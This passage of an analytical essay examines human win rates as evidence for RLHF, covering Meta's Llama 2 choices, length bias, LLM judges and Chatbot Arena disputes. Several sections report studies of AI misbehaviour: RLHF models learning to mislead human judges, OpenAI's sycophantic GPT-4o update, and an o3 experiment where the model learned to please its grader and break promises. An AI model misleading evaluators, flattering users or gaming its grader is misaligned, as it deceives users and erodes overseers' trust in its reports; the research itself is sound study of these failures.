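This explanation is hard to separate from commitment to alignment, because Irving and Amodei had worked on RLHF partly for its value to safety. They also knew OpenAI's results firsthand, including any that were never published. Win rates may have been more convincing to people who knew how the team had collected them than to people who only read about them. Christiano doesn't describe what persuaded DeepMind to fund the work. Anthropic's founders probably needed little persuading, since several of them had helped develop the method.

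### How ChatGPT changed other companies' priorities

ChatGPT came out two weeks after Galactica. Scialom recalls that it upended technology companies and that Meta's leadership wanted a comparable product as soon as possible. Llama 2 became one of the company's main priorities. Meta's first project to collect human feedback for RLHF was a follow-up to Galactica. Scialom doesn't say when that project began, so some interest in RLHF may have come before ChatGPT, but the money and urgency came after.

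Scialom had an annotation budget in the millions of dollars and at first planned to spend most of it on about 100,000 demonstrations. He also planned to collect some preferences for RLHF, "because everyone is doing it". This is unusually direct testimony that a laboratory began collecting preferences partly to imitate its competitors. Scialom already knew the method from his doctoral research on RL for text generation, and he says OpenAI's early RLHF work had inspired some of his papers.

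ChatGPT's commercial success explains when Meta adopted reinforcement learning (RL) much better than published win rates do. Win rates could still have had an indirect effect if they led OpenAI to use RL in ChatGPT and RL made ChatGPT popular, but there is little evidence for either step.

Christiano, a colleague of Schulman's, thinks Schulman's team built ChatGPT. He guesses that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good even without the earlier work, because Schulman specialized in RL and had similar research tastes. A commenter replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialization.

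Whether RL made ChatGPT popular is also in dispute. Christiano argues that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with supervised training on good dialogues. In his view, it succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He had seen direct comparisons of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 that suggested PPO's advantage was real but modest. Those comparisons may not isolate the effect of PPO, since OpenAI could also have changed the data.

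Nathan Lambert, who led RLHF work at the AI company Hugging Face, gives RLHF more credit. In a 2026 lecture, he associates it with the direct, concise and well-formatted replies that made ChatGPT something people could use every day. The two views are compatible if supervised training could have taught the same style. Nobody released a version of ChatGPT trained only with supervised learning, so there is no direct test.

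In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion, relying on another's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, took its behavior as evidence that supervised training could not produce a viable product. Someone pointed out in reply that Sydney often repeated itself, a fault that neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA showed, although neither had been trained with RLHF. Poor supervised training would explain the difference just as well. None of the commenters claimed to know how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

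The same discussion contains a more useful suggestion, that RLHF may improve good responses only slightly but do much more to prevent bad ones. Companies care a great deal about bad responses when they decide whether to release a product, and a win rate barely registers rare ones. Suppose that a new training method prevents a disastrous reply in one conversation out of a hundred and changes nothing else. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate over the old method is

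$$0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 1 = 50.5\%$$

A company could have an excellent reason to adopt that method, and the win rate would hardly show it.

### The comparison that changed minds at Meta

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports, as few published papers do, that many members of the team initially doubted reinforcement learning (RL). They preferred demonstrations, which give a "denser signal" because they show the model what to write at every step, whereas a comparison records only which of two whole answers someone liked better. RL was also known for instability and seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. By the end, the team had concluded that RL was highly effective, especially for the money and time it took.

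To check the quality of their demonstrations, the researchers examined 180 examples, comparing answers written by people with answers from the supervised model. The model's answers were often competitive with the human ones. This comparison changed the team's plans, although it did not include an RL model. They decided that paying people to compare outputs was more worthwhile than paying for more demonstrations.

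Scialom remembers a stronger result, with the model's answer better than the annotator's most of the time. He first suspected that the annotators were bad at their job, but after looking at the answers he concluded that the model was good. The paper gives no win rate for these 180 examples, so we can't tell how much he exaggerates. Either way, the result that turned Meta toward RLHF was a success for supervised fine-tuning, since the model had learned most of what it could from the demonstrations.

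The *Llama 2* paper also explains why the team thought comparisons could improve the model further. Annotators vary in how well they write, and a model that imitates all of them learns from the poor answers too. Even a perfect imitator can't do better than the best annotator. But people can recognize a better answer than they could write. Scialom gives the example of a haiku about language models, which he would find very hard to write, though he could easily choose between two.

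Comparisons are also cheaper to collect than demonstrations, an advantage that both Scialom and the paper mention. If cost were the main reason for the change, we would expect Meta to have looked for the cheapest way to reach a given quality, and cheap demonstrations to have reduced its demand for comparisons.

Meta's figures suggest that it didn't collect comparisons only because they were cheaper. It stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and went on to collect 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. Unless a demonstration cost more than 51 times as much as a comparison, Meta spent more on comparisons in total. The lower price may have let Meta collect more, but the team must also have thought that each extra batch was still improving the model.

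Demonstrations became cheap for the next model, Llama 3. Scialom explains that Llama 2 wrote nearly all the answers used in Llama 3's supervised training, because human-written ones would have been worse. Meta still paid for human preferences, and he says the benefit of collecting more had not leveled off. This suggests that Meta used preferences to improve quality rather than to save money, although Llama 2 could write good demonstrations only because Meta had already paid to train it on preferences.

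Scialom also says that when both of a model's answers to a programming question are bad, choosing the better one teaches the model little. For Llama 3, annotators could correct the better answer, which turned the comparison into a demonstration.

For the first four of five versions of Llama 2-Chat, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one that the reward model scored highest. Meta calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning and counts it as an RL algorithm. It added PPO only after the fourth version.

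Measured by Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat had overtaken ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after the third version, before any PPO. The team warns that these reward models may favor Llama 2-Chat, since it was trained to score well on them. When people compared the final version with ChatGPT on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, it won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%, a win rate of about 52% if ties count as half a win. This human evaluation came too late to explain why Meta chose RLHF, and it couldn't measure how much PPO had added.

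Meta's early procedure closely resembles the one behind OpenAI's default models of 2022. Both companies trained models to imitate the best model outputs, which Meta selected with a reward model and OpenAI with human labelers. Both used PPO for the versions they released later. Human judgments were essential to both procedures, but the published record doesn't show that a win rate convinced either company that it also needed PPO.

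## When does a high win rate mislead?

A model can have a high win rate because the judges also supplied its training data, because its answers are longer, or because the judges miss its mistakes. Even with careful judges, an average of many people's preferences may describe few of those people well.

### Judges who also trained the model

Researchers usually address Ziegler and colleagues' warning about circular evaluation by using judges who supplied no training data. Such held-out labelers also preferred InstructGPT's outputs, although they came from the same vendors as the original labelers.

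Recruiting labelers more widely would solve the problem of shared vendors, but the new labelers would still have the weaknesses most people share. If nearly everyone finds confident answers more believable, a model trained on one group's choices will learn to sound confident, and a second, unconnected group will prefer it for the same reason. Testing with held-out labelers can therefore show that a model hasn't merely learned the tastes of particular people, but it can't rule out that the model has learned to exploit people in general.

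Circularity also affects language models used as judges. In the experiments by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o both supplied example answers for training and judged the trained model. They cite Li and others (2026), who measured how much a judge favors models trained on a related model's output. The average bias score was about 24% when the judge itself had produced the training data, and 3% to 9% when the judge only belonged to the same family as the model that produced it. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing an unrelated judge, which is much easier than avoiding the weaknesses of human judges.

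### How much of the gain comes from length?

Stiennon and colleagues had estimated that length accounted for about a quarter of their best summarizer's lead over the references. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in other settings. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preferences: people's choices between WebGPT answers, votes on technical questions at Stack Exchange, and program-generated preferences from the dialogue dataset RLCD.

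Answers became longer in all three settings. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. They also trained models with a reward that ignored content and depended only on how close an answer came to a target length *L*:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

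| Preferences | Average tokens, SFT → PPO | Share of reward gain left at similar length | Win rate over SFT, normal PPO | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD dialogue | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT questions, almost all of the reward gain disappeared among answers of similar length. A reward based only on length produced about the same win rates as the learned reward in every setting tested. Language models stood in for human judges, so people might have chosen differently. Even so, a win rate of around 60% over the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model is weak evidence that a reward model has learned to recognize better content.

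A preference for longer answers doesn't mean that judges consider only length. On WebGPT questions, the model trained only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers raised the average to 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference by discouraging repetitive padding and pushing the model toward more descriptive answers. Longer answers can also deserve to win because they contain more useful information.

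**Length-controlled win rates.** One remedy is to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline's. They fitted the judge's choices with an extended Bradley-Terry model:

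$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}_m-\text{len}_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The θs are the strengths of the model *m* and the baseline *b*. In the length term, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and φ measures how strongly extra length is associated with winning. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference in length affects the prediction only slightly more than a large one. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions.

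Suppose a model and the baseline are equally strong, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, which raises the predicted win rate from 50% to 65%.

Correcting for length removed most of the benefit of asking for longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own normal answers, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. After the correction, these win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%.

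The length correction treats all of length's influence as bias. If a longer answer won because it included a necessary warning, the correction may unfairly lower the model's win rate. Readers who want thorough answers have reason to look at both the raw and corrected win rates.

Correcting for length also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers won only 3.7% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. A safeguard reduced this to 12.2%. Tsai and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which Zheng and others (2025) gave the same specially crafted answer to every instruction and got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

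Dubois and colleagues report that the new scores correlated better with the Chatbot Arena ranking (0.98 instead of 0.94). But people's votes on Arena also depend on style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the Arena ranking changed after a correction for length and formatting. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends the correction to emoji and emotional tone. Arena acknowledges that this analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers. A regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured, and these corrections don't include factual accuracy.

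### Convincing answers that are wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used programming problems and two-choice questions about long stories, both with known solutions. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people checking code usually tried only a few simple cases.

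Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

| Task | Wrong human verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena-based reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
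| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the first setting, people judged the outputs less accurately than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the programming result. The incorrect programs were harder to read than before RLHF and could pass every test a student wrote.

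Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the code for this experiment. The code cut the stories so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. A model trained this way can still learn to write convincing answers, even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

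Chandna and colleagues then reran the training for the Arena-based setting with a newer model, full stories and a reasoning step before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they restored only the shortened stories, the model did little better than guessing, so most of the improvement depended on seeing the full story. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

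People did accept more wrong answers from those particular models, and the criticism doesn't change that measurement. But in ordinary RLHF, a model can often raise its reward by being right, so the effect may be much smaller there. The original result is more relevant to questions that neither the model nor its judges can answer reliably.

**A confident tone.** Evidence about tone doesn't depend on these training runs. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with factual errors were:

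| Tone | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers got the order of error rates backward, even though the instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They reported the most errors in the cautious answers, which actually had the fewest. Those answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' own rates are rough, because they checked only about 60 answers in each style and weren't neutral judges. But the error rate they found in the assertive answers was eleven times the crowdworkers' rate, and a small sample can't explain a gap that large.

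Hosking and colleagues also asked separate groups to mark errors and to rate overall quality. A factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. In that work, rating accuracy separately from other qualities made language-model judges better at assessing accuracy but didn't significantly improve the judgments of crowdworkers, who can't report errors they haven't noticed.

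### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the following month, OpenAI explained that the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

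Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

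OpenAI's release of an overly agreeable assistant is the clearest real case of a company mistaking approval for quality, although its evidence came from users trying a new version, not from labelers comparing pairs of answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but consider feedback from paid annotators importantly different. Annotators can work from written standards and needn't be judging replies about their own lives. That is a reason to prefer trained labelers' judgments to users' thumbs-up ratings, though labelers who see one reply at a time may also miss the harm of an assistant that always agrees.

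### Models that aim to please the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. As long as the grader rewards good behavior, it behaves just like a model that shares its developers' goals, so a win rate can't distinguish the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that can tell them apart.

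Two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 were trained on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leadership that values honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The second copy should break the promise more often if the model follows its developers, and the first copy should do so more often if it follows the grader.

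| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely on average to follow the grader over users or developers, though the increase varied between evaluations. When the documents contained a conflict between two other authorities, the model's choices changed comparatively little.

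The o3 run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and the graders were automated, so the experiment doesn't show that models with high human win rates have learned to please human judges in this way. It does weaken a common defense of preference tests, which is that a model that behaves well for many different judges will also behave well when nobody is judging. Testing that defense requires changing what the model believes about its judges, as Højmark and colleagues did, because adding more judges doesn't show why the model behaves well.

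### Whose preference is the average?

Labelers in the main OpenAI studies agreed with each other about three-quarters of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in what people want, and a win rate combines the two.

Suppose model A has a 60% win rate over model B. Every judge might pick A 60% of the time, more or less at random, or 60% of the judges might always prefer A while the other 40% always prefer B. In the second case, a company that switched everyone to A would disappoint 40% of its users every time. Measuring how often judges agree wouldn't help, because two randomly chosen judges would agree 52% of the time in both cases. Researchers can tell the cases apart only by collecting several judgments from each person.

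In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena, then compared each person's ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings but only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry strengths, hardly better than a random order. They conclude that most users' preferences differ greatly from the average.

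That conclusion is probably too strong. A person who votes 25 times among 20 models sees each model only two or three times on average, so chance must account for much of the difference between rankings. The two methods gave very different correlations from the same votes, which suggests that the choice of method matters a lot with so little data. A better test would be whether a ranking based on half of a person's votes predicts the other half more accurately than the overall ranking does.

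A researcher can at least report how the judges' votes split. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language-model judges to estimate what share of people would prefer each answer, instead of naming one winner. These estimates would distinguish an even split from an 80–20 split. Most of the training and test labels came from another language model playing various personas, so the results are weak evidence that such judges can predict real disagreement among people.

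### Do Arena votes fit the Bradley-Terry model?

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the Bradley-Terry model on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Bradley-Terry assumes that each language model has a single strength, and they expected this assumption to fail for closely related models. Two versions of one model have most of their traits in common, so voters have only a few differences to judge, and the better version should win more consistently than its results against unrelated models would lead one to expect.

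To measure this, they multiplied the difference in strength by a factor *k* that depends on how two models are related:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)$$

For unrelated models, *k* is 1 by definition. Leaving out ties, the researchers estimated *k* at 1.37 for two versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A *k* of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of their decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

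A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, with a less certain estimate of 1.24 for two versions of one model. The main estimate also depends on how ties are counted. Voters called ties more often between related models, and counting each tie as half a win reduced the estimate from 1.37 to 1.19.

The failure has little effect on the leaderboard, since the order of the models barely changed after Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it. It matters more to a laboratory that wants to know how often its new model beats the old one, because predictions from the overall ranking tend to understate the difference. They can also overstate it, as the formula did with InstructGPT's lead over its relative trained on FLAN. Comparing the two models directly avoids both errors.

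### What to ask of a reported win rate

Interpreting a high win rate starts with knowing who judged the outputs, what instructions they had, and whether they or people like them supplied the training preferences. The judges' agreement rate also helps, because it indicates how high a win rate could plausibly go. The prompts should resemble the reader's own use of the model, and the baseline should be a model that someone has tried to make work well.

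Average output lengths should appear beside the raw win rate, preferably with a length-controlled win rate too. If the judges were language models, it also matters whether one of them helped train the winner.

Correctness still needs an independent check, by experts with enough time and sources or by tests with known answers. The check is most informative when it covers the same outputs the judges compared. Where one answer is right and the other wrong, researchers can report how often the judges chose the right one. If the judges chose it only about half the time, the win rate is not evidence of accuracy, however many comparisons it includes.

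## Did human win rates in fact replace automatic metrics?

Human win rates did not replace automatic metrics in published research on text generation. Nearly every paper still reports an automatic metric, and few human evaluations compare one system's output with another's. Win rates did become a central measure for large general-purpose models, but language models soon replaced people for much of the judging.

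Some critics of the old metrics had expected them to be replaced more completely. In *Future of NLG evaluation* (2023), Reiter suggested that BLEU and ROUGE might be "ancient history" by 2025, with language models doing most automatic evaluation and careful human evaluation standard in prestigious papers.

### Two counts of published papers

Two surveys from 2026 examined how researchers evaluated generated text. *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026) searched 24,291 papers on text generation for keywords such as "human evaluation" and the names of metrics. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to read 14,171 conference papers, then narrowed these to 3,334 about systems that write open-ended text.

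| | Schmidtová and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1952 to 2025 | 2020 to 2025 |
| Share of papers on translation | Over half | 25% |
| Automatic metrics | About 55% of papers since 2020 use nothing else | About 95% of papers use at least one |
| Human evaluation | 34 to 42% every year since 2018 | Fell from 51% to 43% |
| LLM judges | 19 papers in 2023, 224 in 2025 | Under 1% before 2023, 46% in 2025 |

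The two rows on automatic metrics are compatible. In the keyword count, over 30% of recent papers combine automatic metrics with human evaluation, in addition to the 55% that use metrics alone. Only 2 or 3% use human evaluation alone, so researchers who collect human judgments nearly always report a metric too.

Those human judgments are rarely win rates. Schmidtová and colleagues found ranking or pairwise comparison in 13.2% of the 8,894 papers with human evaluation, which is less than 5% of all the papers they studied. The 13.2% figure covers all years, and keyword searches miss some cases. But the most common method they detected was rating on a scale, and its share of human evaluations rose from 13.8% in 2015 to 28.7% in 2025.

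The surveys differ on how common human evaluation is mainly because translation researchers seldom use it. Yang and colleagues found it in only 26% of translation papers. If translation made up half of their papers instead of a quarter, and 26% of translation papers still used human evaluation, their overall figures would fall from 51% and 43% to about 43% and 37%, close to the range in the keyword count.

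The keyword count and the study by Yang and colleagues also differ on whether human evaluation is declining. I give more weight to Yang and colleagues because they used the same four conferences throughout. The keyword count includes workshops and small conferences up to 2022 but only nine major venues afterwards. Workshop papers report human evaluation less often, so dropping them may have hidden a decline.

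The gap on LLM judges is too large for the choice of papers to explain. The other figures in the keyword count imply that its 224 papers with LLM judges were between 11% and 15% of that year's total. Even if half of the 2025 papers were about translation and none of those used a judge, the share among the rest would be below 30%, not 46%. The keyword search required a model's name followed by a word such as "evaluates", so it probably missed many papers. The other survey used language models, and nearly all the errors researchers found in a sample of their output were false positives. The boundary between an LLM judge and a learned metric was also sometimes unclear. The true figure is probably between the two.

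Neither survey shows that researchers simply replaced human evaluators with LLM judges. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers using an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to include human evaluation. But in question answering, human evaluation fell sharply as LLM judges became more common.

### Translation kept BLEU

BLEU is still most common in translation, its original task. Yang and colleagues found it in 81.5% of translation papers, and in 87.4% of those that covered only translation. They calculated that translation papers are 2.63 times as likely to report BLEU as papers on other tasks, which implies that about 31% of those other papers use it.

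The main change in translation was the addition of COMET, a neural network trained on human judgments of translations. COMET compares the output with both the source sentence and the reference. It has been the second most common metric in translation papers since 2022. That year, the report on WMT's annual test of metrics had "Stop Using BLEU" in its title, but most researchers responded by reporting COMET alongside BLEU.

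Translation researchers have better reason than others to rely on automatic scores. WMT still collects human judgments on a large scale, so they can check how well each metric agrees with people. A COMET score is therefore supported by human evaluation even in a paper that includes none of its own. Schmidtová and colleagues point out that most other kinds of text generation have nothing comparable to WMT.

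Small translation metrics can also compete with much larger general-purpose judges. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 relative of COMET that needs no reference text, on pairs of translations that were hard to tell apart. In 86% of the English-to-Chinese pairs, it picked the translation that people had rated higher, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For Chinese to English, GPT-4o was well ahead, 77% to 59%.

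These points support learned metrics more than BLEU. Yang and colleagues attribute BLEU's survival partly to old datasets, which usually come with a single reference translation and make word overlap easy to compute. Many researchers also use metrics without saying which quality they are meant to measure. In a sample of 50 papers, the annotators agreed that the text specified this for only 21% of the metrics, and the figure for BLEU was 12%.

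The usual argument for comparing output with a human-written reference also weakens as models improve. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, observes that some generated texts are now better than what a person would write. A metric that rewards similarity to the reference can then give a system a lower score because its text is better.

### Win rates without human judges

Researchers working on large models continued to use win rates, but often had a language model judge the outputs instead of people. Two benchmarks from 2023 made this routine. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers or picks the better of two. AlpacaEval also uses GPT-4 as the judge, and has corrected for answer length since 2024.

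The case for replacing human judges with language models rested on how often the two agreed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, leaving out ties, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. With a model as the judge, a developer could get a win rate in minutes without hiring anyone.

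A win rate from an LLM judge is an automatic metric, because a program computes it without human judges. Unlike BLEU, it doesn't depend on a reference text, but it has the same basic weakness, which is that a developer can improve the score without improving the text. It also needs the same kind of validation, which researchers often skip. Of the 679 papers Yang and colleagues found that used LLM judges, only 254 compared the judge's verdicts with people's.

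When researchers did compare LLM judges with people, agreement depended on which quality they were judging. In a sample of 70 papers, LLM judges agreed fairly well with people about overall quality, but the median correlation on fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. So an LLM judge may be good enough to rank two chatbots overall but unreliable for judging which writes more coherently.

According to Arena (2026), LLM judges also prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Reiter warns that some crowdworkers now cheat by having a language model do the evaluation, so a published "human" win rate may come partly from an LLM judge.

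### Chatbot Arena and its public votes

Chatbot Arena calculates win rates from votes that anybody can cast. Visitors talk to two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one, and the site reveals the names only afterwards (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). It collected about 4,700 valid votes in its first week. The site, now called Arena, became the best-known ranking of language models.

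Arena's advantage over the laboratories' own studies is that the judges ask their own questions and the developer doesn't choose the baseline. But models face different opponents, so averaging their win rates would favor those with weaker opponents. Arena instead estimates each model's strength by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, then converts the estimates to a scale like Elo's. It originally used ordinary Elo ratings.

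Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that large companies had an unfair advantage in this ranking. They examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models, and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions on the site and published only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions in the main arena in one month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

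**Picking the best of many scores.** The statistical argument is the same as for best-of-*n*. Suppose a company tests *N* versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of τ, and Arena measures each with a standard error of *s*. If both follow a normal distribution, the highest measured score will on average exceed the mean of the versions by

$$a_N\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$$

where $a_N$ is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Luck contributes the share $s^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of this lead. The rest is real, in the sense that voters on the site do prefer the chosen version.

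Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering one of Cohere's models twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This is correct, since the scores differed by 17 points and each had a standard error of about 11. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company allowed to choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. With errors of this size, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

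The two sides also disagreed about how large the advantage could become. Singh and colleagues report the gain in their simulation as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the size of the gain depended on a spread that the critics had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

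A rough calculation suggests that LMArena's figure counts only luck. A win rate based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or 6 Elo points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. But a company's versions differ in quality. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the top scorer of 27 versions would lead the average by about 27 points. Luck would account for only 5 of those points, and the other 22 would remain after new votes.

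Whether those 22 points are a problem depends on what the ranking is for. LMArena says helping companies find their best model is "a good thing". Singh and colleagues think companies are fitting their models to Arena's voters instead of making them more useful. Llama 4 Maverick is a good example for the critics. In April 2025, the version near the top of the ranking was tuned for conversation and was not the one Meta had released.

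Companies also learn from the prompts that Arena visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. To test how much this data could help, they fine-tuned a model on three mixtures of the same total size, with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% with 70%. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

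This is evidence that a developer can train for a particular audience, but it doesn't show how far a model would rise on the public ranking. LMSYS (2024) built Arena-Hard from prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. LMArena points out that an LLM judge scores the answers to its 500 prompts, without human votes.

One dispute seems to have been about what counts as an open model. LMArena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the figure at 40.9%. In the version of the paper with the figures above, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%. Together that is 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

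LMArena said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test models this way. It agreed to mark retired models clearly. It also agreed that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the resulting score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not commit to publishing every private score, which was the critics' first recommendation.

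By June 2026, Arena's annualized revenue from selling detailed evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies had reached $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. This strengthens the case for publishing the private scores, though it doesn't show that the rankings are biased.

### From votes to completed tasks

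In 2026, Arena began ranking agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, searching the web and editing files. A visitor can compare two short answers in a minute, but comparing two software projects could take hours. Arena (2026) therefore dropped pairwise votes for this ranking. It assigns each session a model at random and records what happens. In the first version, the ranking averaged five measures:

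| Measure | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user marks the task as done |
| Praise or complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Recovery from errors | The agent needs few commands to get past a failed one |
| Invented tools | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist |

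For each measure, Arena compares a model's average outcome with the average over all *K* models:

$$\text{net improvement}(m) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[Y \mid k]$$

Here *Y* is the outcome of a session. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, because no model systematically gets the easier tasks.

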